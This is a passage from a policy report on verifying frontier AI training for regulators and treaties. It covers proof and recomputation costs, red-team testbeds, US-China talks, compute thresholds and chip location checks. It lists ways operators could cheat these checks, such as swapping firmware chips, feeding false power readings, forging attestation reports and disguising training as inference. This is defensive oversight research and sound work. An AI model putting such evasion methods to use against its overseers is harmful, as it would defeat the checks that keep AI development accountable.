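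Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that verification would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a training run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which they assume has a budget of $100 million. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order so that the developer can repeat its work exactly. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, the fixed order slowed training by 1.6 per cent for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent for texts of 8,192. Longer texts could therefore raise the cost.

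The proofs themselves would cost only about $326,000, because the auditor would rarely ask for a large one. Proving one complete update would take 1,024 chips seven hours and cost about $14,000, so the plan includes ten of these proofs and 10,600 smaller challenges. Checking only the total compute could cost $15,000 to $25,000. For instance, if a developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it.

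These prices are estimates for a system that doesn't exist yet. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, for a full language model in the number formats that AI chips use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such a proof their riskiest milestone and say a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the system. They list 13 open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially built chips.

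They also expect roughly 100 to 1,000 undetected chip errors in a run of this size, so someone cheating could blame a mismatch on these errors, as they could with recomputation.

The design also covers only the pretraining of dense models in one data centre. It leaves out sparse models, reinforcement learning and training spread over several sites, which many frontier developers now use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose dense pretraining because it is the simplest case and every later version of a model depends on its pretraining.

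Progress on proving inference partly supports their optimism. In 2024, zkLLM took almost 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, about 20 times as fast per token. The comparison is rough because the systems used different chips and settings, and neither had to prove a backward pass.

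### Attestation, proof and recomputation compared

Developers can also combine these methods. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that fingerprints intermediate results during training and later reruns a sample of the work in a sealed environment. The system slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. The table compares the three methods separately.

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
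|---|---|---|---|
| Trust required | The chip's designer, factory and key holder, and the physical security of the machines | The mathematics and the proof software; the frontier proposal also needs trustworthy network taps or cards | Guards, network taps and the verifier's own computers in the rerun facility |
| Information revealed | Fingerprints of the software, and any result the approved program releases | The claim, the fingerprints and the rough size of the model | Fingerprints and a verdict, though the data and weights must enter the facility |
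| Cost | Training 11 to 24 per cent slower on eight chips; not measured across thousands | At least 1,000 times the original computing for a full proof; an estimated 2 to 10 per cent of the training budget for a sampled one | About 3 per cent of the run's computing to repeat 300 of 10,000 segments, plus storage and equipment |
| Maturity | On sale for single machines, but not secure against states | Demonstrated for single fine-tuning updates; the frontier version is a design | Exact reruns demonstrated for inference; no complete system for frontier training |

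## Public test sites and joint experiments between states

Researchers have mostly tested the methods in the last three sections one at a time, on machines they control. Two small companies are now trying to combine several methods into working systems: Lucid Computing, a start-up, at a government-funded institute in Europe, and Amodo Design, the firm behind the memory-wiping tests, in Sheffield. States could also test verification equipment at each other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear explosions in 1988. Washington and Beijing agreed to a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026, but none of the terms reported so far includes verification.

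### Lucid Computing's testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site inside a research institute that runs computer clusters for users in its country. Everything known about the site comes from Lucid and Amodo, which works in the same small field. Lucid does not say who pays for the project or name the institute, so outsiders cannot ask the institute for its account.

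Each test starts with a claim, such as that a cluster ran only inference during the reporting period. Lucid chooses mechanisms that could support the claim and installs them on machines doing real work. The institute's red team then tries to defeat the mechanisms. The first round uses two servers, each with eight H100 chips, and covers three claims. The last column matches each claim with an attack from Lucid's list.

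| Claim | Evidence | One way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity built into the server's hardware, plus checks of its physical location | Swap the memory chip that holds the server's firmware |
| How the operator uses them | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | Feed the system false power readings |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation by the processors and AI chips | Forge the signed report |

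A computer inside the cluster compares all this evidence with the list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so nobody can later remove an entry unnoticed. The system keeps measurements of the network traffic but not the traffic itself. This protects the institute's users, but a verifier could not rerun a suspicious job from the recorded data months later. Lucid plans to build separate prototypes for recomputation and let red teams attack those too.

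The institute controls the attacks, and its red team writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. The two sides agree before testing how they will publish the results, and they have to publish failures as well as successes. Most of the studies of disguised training described earlier lacked this separation, because the researchers who built a detector also invented the disguises it had to recognise. People who do both may overlook the same weakness each time, and a company selling verification equipment has an incentive not to search thoroughly for weaknesses.

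Lucid has set four targets. The system should:

- estimate computing from power readings with an error of at most 10 per cent, measured against benchmarks for the H100;
- detect any unauthorised move of the chips;
- detect network traffic above an approved level;
- end the test cycle with every serious software vulnerability found along the way repaired.

An error of 10 per cent would be much smaller than the 30 per cent the EU allows developers. On the 87-day example run, it would amount to about nine days of training. But a benchmark uses an honest workload, and the experiments by Kimpson, Baker and Graham showed how much computing a dishonest operator can hide behind a normal-looking energy reading. Lucid's estimator could therefore meet its target and still fail when an operator cheats, so the red team's attempts at power fraud will be more informative than the benchmark figure.

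Even if all 16 chips trained a model for the project's planned 18 months at the speed assumed in earlier sections, they would complete only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Lucid acknowledges that this is not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest part to be the number of devices and making sure each one is installed correctly. The system also cannot detect undeclared chips, and it limits leaks through side channels without eliminating them. Lucid says the result will not be good enough for a treaty.

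A system that survived the attacks would show that known chips stayed in place, did roughly the declared amount of work and loaded the declared model. None of these three claims covers the data or code used in training, but confirming them would still be useful to a regulator, who today has only the developer's word for all three. Lucid also intends to publish its job-list format, attack methods and installation documents, which other groups could reuse even if its own design fails.

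Lucid Computing has a second, simpler test site in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. According to its *ai infra field guide*, researchers can use one cabinet there for free if they commit to publishing what they find. The site is for testing power, network and physical methods in realistic conditions, and Lucid does not guarantee that it will have AI chips.

### Amodo's recomputation pilot

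Amodo's pilot reruns some of the operator's work to check whether the operator described it truthfully. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the pilot in one line, as network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. DiFR compares a rerun with the original token by token, which would show whether the declared model could have produced the recorded output.

Since DiFR checks inference, the pilot concerns finished models. Amodo lists three claims that a future agreement might need to check: that certain chips do only inference, that the model running on them has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The pilot is closest to the second. If the tap missed no traffic and the reruns matched, a verifier would have good evidence that the operator had not swapped out the approved model. That matters for automated AI research, where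 a company may run the dangerous model internally and never sell it. Checking the third claim would require exact reruns of weight updates, and the methods for that are less advanced.

Amodo has a cluster in the north of England for this work but, unlike Lucid, has not announced an outside red team. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, invites the UK AI Security Institute to serve as the red team. The institute would first review the design. It might later try to disguise training as inference and see whether Amodo's equipment detected it. Milton adds that this could be done without funding any outside group.

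Neither company has reported results. Lucid cites a status report in which Amodo grades the field's progress as poor in every area except the algorithms. Amodo rates the security of the rerun computers, the reporting of results, the correct installation of taps and the physical security of sites as "not on track". It also found that nobody had begun testing recomputation systems by attacking them. Both companies have a financial interest in the gaps Amodo is grading, but the grades agree with the research papers, which also describe parts of a system rather than a whole one.

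### Who pays for the research

Milton estimated in August 2026 that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full time on AI verification. There were fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. Total spending to date on technical research aimed at international coordination was below £15 million, and possibly £5 million to £10 million.

Milton admits to "talking our own book". A low estimate of the field's size makes a modest grant to a company like Amodo seem to go further, and Milton argues that £10 million would put Britain in the lead. The estimate also leaves out work that companies fund because customers want it, such as the confidential-computing features of Nvidia's chips. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a verification workshop in May, so many more people contribute to the field than work on it full time. Still, the field would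 be small unless the estimate were wrong by a large factor. The UK AI Security Institute alone receives more than four times as much each year as Milton thinks the whole world has ever spent on this research.

If the estimate is roughly right, no government was running a large programme of this kind by last summer, including in the United States, the EU, Germany, Canada, Australia or Britain. Governments have supported smaller or related work. The institute hosting Lucid's testbed receives public funding, and the UK AI Security Institute took part in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. According to Lawfare, companies and public institutes could already use the pilot's approach, which is based on confidential computing, at scale to produce credible findings about AI systems. The pilot is a partial exception to Milton's statement that a joint paper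 on the kind of work Amodo does would be the first with any government collaborator.

Milton wants the institute to set up a verification team, modelled on its existing red team, that would do its own research and coordinate other British groups. The team's experts could work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on network defence, because a system meant to resist a hostile state needs to be tested by attackers as skilled as that state's. Milton also suggests a joint fund with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for ambitious research and already has a programme called Safeguarded AI. Both the team and the fund are still proposals.

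The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly recommends that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together. Pooling the work makes sense when there are so few engineers. But in an agreement between rivals, China would have no more reason to trust a tool that the American and British institutes developed together than one that America developed alone.

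### What the Cold War experiments tested

Milton and Amodo both point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither superpower had ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, based on readings from distant seismometers. But the rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock at the American site in Nevada, so a formula based on American tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

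In August 1988 the United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada while Soviet scientists took measurements on site. In September American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk in the same way. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet government preferred seismometers. Both sides could now compare the two methods on the same explosions, and they had a reliable figure for at least one test at each site, which they could use to correct readings taken from a distance. In 1990 the two governments agreed on detailed rules that used both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December.

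Relations were already improving, so the experiment was not the only reason for the agreement. But the two sides had been arguing about whether a method worked, and the experiment gave them shared data on how well it did. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment for AI by training a public model, containing no secrets, on a Chinese cluster and then on an American one. Each side would attach its own power meters and network taps, estimate the compute, and compare its estimate with the known answer. Using both clusters would matter because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different amounts of energy per operation, much as the rock differed between Nevada and Kazakhstan, and a verifier who had measured only one type would misjudge the other.

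According to Milton, the UK ran a series of mock inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990 to learn whether a host could prove compliance without revealing confidential information. The exercises prepared for the treaty banning chemical weapons, although campaigners for AI verification usually mention them alongside nuclear arms control. They helped develop what the treaty calls managed access, under which the host may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, and inspectors may choose at random which buildings to enter. If the host refuses access to something, it has to find another way to show that nothing forbidden is there.

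The comparison with AI fails because computation is harder to observe. A seismometer can detect a nuclear explosion from another country, and chemical inspectors can take a sample. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is calculating without special tools. Those tools have to connect to the machine, so the host must accept a foreign device on its most valuable equipment.

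Managed access is also less useful when inspectors need to examine the computer itself. At a chemical plant, the host can switch off its screens and still let inspectors test for nerve agents, but at a data centre, the file inspectors need as evidence is often the one the host needs to keep secret. The nearest equivalent to managed access there is the guarded rerun facility described earlier.

An underground test was also a single event at a known place, whereas a training run lasts for months and may be spread over several sites. The limit on nuclear tests was one number that physicists knew how to define, but experts still dispute which operations count in a training run. A joint experiment on a declared cluster would not reveal a secret one. The scientists of 1988 were comparing methods that their governments had spent decades developing. Amodo itself mentions Project Vela, an American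 programme to detect nuclear tests, which began almost 30 years before the joint experiment. AI verification is closer to the stage nuclear verification had reached at the start of Vela than to the stage it had reached by 1988.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The talks between the United States and China grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement at first. The roadmap lists verification among the concerns that could derail the dialogue. The two governments had held a first session by the time Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

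That visit produced two arrangements, both announced in a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The first is a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named with President Trump's preferred term for AI, in which the countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits". The second is a channel for communicating about incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that there was no formal AI agreement.

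An incident channel relies on reporting by the country whose model caused the problem. That country decides whether to call, and the other side has to take its word for what happened. Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Seven weeks later, the governments had still not published a threshold or said who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not list that subject.

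Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. The guardrails therefore do not yet have a defined object, quantity or threshold that anyone could check.

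Bessent was more specific the next day. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, he describes an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The principle is clear, but it would be among the hardest AI promises to verify. An officer who reads an AI system's recommendation for two seconds before approving an attack is "involved", and the evidence would be on the most secret computers either country owns. The agreement also concerns how AI is used, not how it is trained.

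Trade policy complicates cooperation on hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A device that proves where a chip is would help verify a treaty, but it would also help Washington enforce those restrictions. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an American proposal for location checks was meant to enforce them.

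Specialists disagree about how much to expect. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports on an October discussion at the Brookings Institution. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said no when asked whether arms control was a suitable framework, citing different perceptions of the risk and a lack of the data that such negotiations need. Kyle Chan of Brookings preferred to start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges, for example on building test environments that can contain a model. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the value both countries place on AI competition makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together.

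Lewis's point about data is a good argument against negotiating a treaty now, but it also supports joint experiments. Neither government knows how often a power meter would wrongly flag an honest data centre, and they could find out without accepting any limit on training. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The reported terms don't rule that out, and the next chance to raise it is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet.

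### A paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Researchers from both sides have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the non-profit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) by Sabrina Shih, Song Yuxin and ten colleagues, among them Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong from China and Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from the West. They look at past cooperation between the two countries, ask how broad goals can become "concrete, checkable claims", and group the ways of checking them into three complementary approaches:

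- Oversight-based verification, which would naturally include the audits, interviews and inspections discussed earlier.
- Proof-based verification, where cryptographic proofs and recomputation seem to fit best.
- Infrastructure-based verification, which points to the chips, meters and network equipment in data centres.

The grouping is useful for diplomats because each approach requires a different concession. Oversight requires a state to admit people, while infrastructure requires it to admit equipment or trust equipment from a foreign manufacturer. A proof requires neither in principle, and some Chinese experts find that attractive. Dong Ting argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on Tsinghua University's website, that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. So far this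 is practical only for computations much smaller than a complete frontier training run, which would take far too much computing power to prove.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could research these tools in a way both would trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take contact with the relevant authorities and companies, as well as more research and testing.

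Lucid's project suggests some of the terms that such research would need to settle, starting with who attacks the system. In Europe, the institute's red team is independent of the builder, but a Chinese official would not accept an American team's assurance that it had tried hard to break an American device. Each country would need its own attackers, with equal access to the same equipment. Publication would be harder to agree on. Lucid has promised to report failures openly, whereas a state that finds a flaw in a verification device has a reason to keep it secret and exploit it later. The partners could reduce this temptation by letting either side veto a device it no longer trusts and by never relying on one device alone. They would also have to choose hardware that each side would let the other examine. Older chips and public models would be enough for a first experiment and would make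 export controls less of an obstacle.

### A host without frontier developers

If neither rival trusts the other's laboratory, a third country could provide one. *AI needs trust*, an article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in September 2026, proposes Australia. A country with leading AI developers might go easy on them during inspections, or use inspections to learn their competitors' methods. Australia has no frontier developer to favour and no frontier programme that could use those methods.

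The article relies heavily on the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty. The negotiations required consensus, so a single state could block the text, and Australia took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and one of its offices has handled nuclear and chemical verification for years.

This precedent is weaker than it looks because the test ban has still not entered into force. Several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A middle power could rescue the text but could not make the great powers accept it. The precedent is stronger than it looks in another respect, because the monitoring stations work even without the treaty in force. Governments built them before the treaty bound anyone, and AI verification could also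 develop before a binding agreement.

Australia's geography would be much less valuable for verifying AI training than for monitoring nuclear tests. Its stations pick up vibrations and radioactive particles from across the southern hemisphere, but a sensor in the Northern Territory could not detect a training run in Inner Mongolia. A host state would have to contribute in other ways, such as providing a test site, training inspectors, or supplying the third party's computers in MIRI's rerun facility.

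The Lowy Institute article suggests starting with power monitoring. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development, and operators could volunteer to install instruments and admit researchers. New buildings could include the equipment from the start, which would be cheaper than adding it to a working site and would address the installation problem that worries Lucid. These experiments would also supply readings from real facilities, which the simulated detector described earlier lacks.

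Australia does not yet have an organisation to run public test sites and joint experiments with other states. Its AI Safety Institute, announced in December 2025, has A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit mandate for verification. Australia's safeguards office has verification experience, but only for nuclear and chemical weapons. The article recommends that the two design a research programme together.

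Neutrality is the larger problem. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia also shares intelligence closely with the United States, so a Chinese developer could fear that anything an Australian inspector learned would reach Washington. An agreement between the Australian government and Anthropic on joint safety evaluations may be sensible for testing models, but it would not make Australia seem more neutral to China. The case for Britain has similar weaknesses. Milton presents the UK as a country that does not train frontier models, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

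The article's more modest suggestion, that Australia contribute to a multilateral body, is easier to defend. Washington and Beijing would each worry about different members, but drawing inspectors from several countries would make it harder for any one country to pass on secrets or shield a friend. A first experiment also doesn't require a neutral host. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each opened its own nuclear test site to the other, within a month and on matching terms, without involving a third country.

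## How policy labs shape the requirements

Most of the designs described so far came from policy labs at universities, think tanks and non-profits, and governments commissioned few of them. The labs have had the most success with compute thresholds, which are now law in the EU and California. In early December 2026 the US Congress was considering a requirement to check where exported AI chips are. The labs' work on verifying training itself has led to pilots and voluntary promises but no legal requirement.

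A paper can come before a law without influencing it. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that officials used, a report they commissioned or cited, or a researcher who went to work for them.

### Who the labs are and who pays for them

RAND is the largest of these organisations and has advised the US government since the 1940s. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is part of the University of Oxford. MIRI is an independent non-profit whose technical governance team designs treaty verification. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to promote outside audits of AI companies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) both study AI chips and export controls. The Safe AI Forum brings Chinese and Western researchers together.

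| Product | What it offers a regulator or developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim definition | A statement that evidence could disprove | The four subgoals in the RAND working paper |
| Threat model | An account of who might cheat, and with what resources | The four assurance levels for audits |
| Reference design | Something engineers can build and attack | MIRI's network taps and guarded rerun facility |
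| Draft rule | Wording that officials can copy | The Federation of American Scientists' changes to Executive Order 14409 |
| Meeting of experts | A shared view of which problems to tackle first | The May meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* |

Much of the money comes from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). In October 2023 it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. The grant's uses include a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research aimed at policymakers, according to Good Ventures' grant record, *RAND Corporation* (2023).

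The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. By May 2026 it was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations working on problems such as verification. The organisers of the AViD workshop were offering research grants, and RAND, Amodo and Lucid Computing were hiring engineers to build prototypes. A newcomer could find training, money and a job within a small group of organisations. This helps a young field grow quickly, but it leaves few outsiders who know enough to criticise the group's work.

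### Compute thresholds: from research to law

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy lab in Oxford, make the case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate how much they will use before training begins. A cloud company can help confirm the amount without learning the developer's methods. Because compute is expensive, rules based on these thresholds also apply mainly to wealthy companies.

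Heim and Koessler recommended using thresholds only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would receive closer scrutiny, and tests of its abilities would then determine which precautions it needed.

Their paper appeared in May 2024, too late to have influenced the first thresholds. President Biden's order had set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and EU negotiators had agreed on 10^25 by the end of that year. Only a few earlier papers had proposed governing AI through compute.

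The best evidence of a lab's influence concerns RAND's role in the American order. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, collected it in a hostile letter to Matheny in September 2024. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped the White House with the order. A RAND spokesperson said it gave initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the reporting duty and its threshold. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress weeks earlier.

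Cruz's letter is partisan and relies heavily on Politico, but RAND itself confirms some involvement in the drafting. None of this evidence shows who chose the number 10^26. The origin of the EU's number is also unclear. Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy using these thresholds had justified them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom had commissioned, advised against using training compute as the only test and suggested it might work best as an easy first screen. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, whose main duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as its compute. The law fits the advice, although legislators could have thought of a revenue test themselves.

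### Hooker's objection and the replies

Hooker ran the research lab of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, when she wrote her essay. She concluded that thresholds "as currently implemented are shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She also argued that the rules defined FLOP so loosely that developers could choose a convenient way to count.

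One of Hooker's examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with over 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is smaller, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Falcon still took about five times as much compute by the formula C = 6ND, so the example supports Hooker's argument. But both models were far below 10^25 FLOP, so it is little evidence of whether the most dangerous models will be above that threshold.

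In an updated version of their paper, Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker lacked nuance about what thresholds can and should do. A filter can still be useful if it lets through some low-compute models and catches some harmless ones, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of risk. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

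*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules about process from rules about substance. A badly placed threshold only creates some paperwork if the law just requires developers to register large models, but the government needs a careful cost-benefit analysis to restrict how they may release a model. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the more sceptical newsletter Hyperdimensional, reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts the American threshold as a temporary way to get four companies talking to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose substantial burdens.

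Later developments have strengthened Hooker's point about fixed thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model trained below the threshold may match one above it if the user uses enough computing power on each answer. A revised threshold would then have to depend on how people use a model as well as on how its developer trained it. The number of models above the thresholds is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

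Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much. Developers now rely much more on post-training, so the EU's broader count looks like the better choice.

Hooker proposed replacing the fixed compute threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but a developer could not know before training whether its model would fall in the top group. It would also require more verification than a fixed threshold, because the regulator would need trustworthy figures from every company to calculate the cut-off.

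Researchers still disagree, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). Hooker's objection matters most when crossing the threshold has serious consequences, so it is a weak argument against requiring a notification and a much stronger one against a ban.

### How a chip can show where it is

Export controls limit which countries may buy the most advanced American AI chips, but the US government has no reliable way to learn where the chips end up. Satellite positioning is a poor solution. Its signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Its authors prefer to time a message:

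1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its built-in secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and the time. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip puts the chip at most 100 kilometres away.

Suppose the owner says a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's signed reply after 6 milliseconds. That means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. The southern coast of China is almost 1,900 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 18 milliseconds.

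An operator who delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. However, IAPS warns that a private fibre line can carry messages faster than the ordinary internet. An operator with such a line could make a distant chip look closer if the verifier based its estimates on normal internet speeds instead of the speed of light. The location estimate is accurate to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method, so it can often rule out a country but cannot confirm that a chip is in a particular building.

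IAPS estimated that a system for verifying chip locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Using existing cloud servers, as a demonstration on Nvidia H100s did with Google's, might reduce that cost.

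### The Chip Security Act

IAPS published its proposal in 2024. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated that July, lists several acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits, company certifications and "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". IAPS describes the same method in the same terms. The shared word "landmark" suggests, but does not prove, that the drafters copied IAPS, because engineers who locate computers on the internet also call such servers landmarks.

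In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected to the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

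The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act the same month. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its central provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner could move smuggled chips before inspectors arrived.

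In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) indicated that the Act would probably be added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The negotiated bill appeared on 8 December and included the Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of other outlets' reporting. The requirement was close to becoming law, but both chambers still had to vote.

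In a separate CSET study, *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen concluded that location checks on chips were affordable, though not trivially cheap, and would give investigators useful leads. They also thought the checks had serious weaknesses that had received too little attention. They recommended letting companies try different methods before the government settled on one, and sending inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

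The Act would help verify only a small part of a training claim, because a successful check shows roughly where a chip is but not what it computes. The committee's version covers only exported chips, so a verifier would learn nothing from it about an American developer's domestic cluster or a Chinese cluster built with Huawei chips.

### Verifiable claims, from 2020 to 2026

The general idea of verifying what developers say is older than either law. In April 2020 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and almost 60 co-authors from about 30 organisations published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that principles and promises were not enough and that developers should make claims others could check. They proposed ten mechanisms in three groups:

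- Institutions: outside audits, red teams, rewards for finding bias and safety problems, and shared reports of incidents.
- Software: audit trails, better ways to interpret models, and machine learning that protects private data.
- Hardware: secure AI chips, precise measurement of computing, and computing power for academic researchers.

Most of the list is recognisable in the 2026 proposals. But the 2020 paper was a research agenda and didn't explain how a rival state could check a secret training run.

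The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* in 2025. In lead author Harack's summary, verification is possible but hard. Companies and governments could begin with existing technology, but a more complete system would take a few years of research and engineering. For the most sensitive data, the report proposes a data centre that both sides oversee. The developer's own hardware would record commitments during the original computation. The developer would later bring the data to the shared site, where computers would confirm that it matched the commitments and check it against the rules.

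In 2026 the Oxford initiative published the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues, who expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Brundage returned to the institutional side of the 2020 agenda in the auditing paper, which sets out four assurance levels.

Governments and developers have adopted parts of this work. The UK AI Security Institute took part in a pilot of confidential testing, and Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. The White House accord promised external auditors in September 2026, eight months after the auditing paper, but the timing alone is not evidence that the paper influenced the accord.

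### Where the labs disagree

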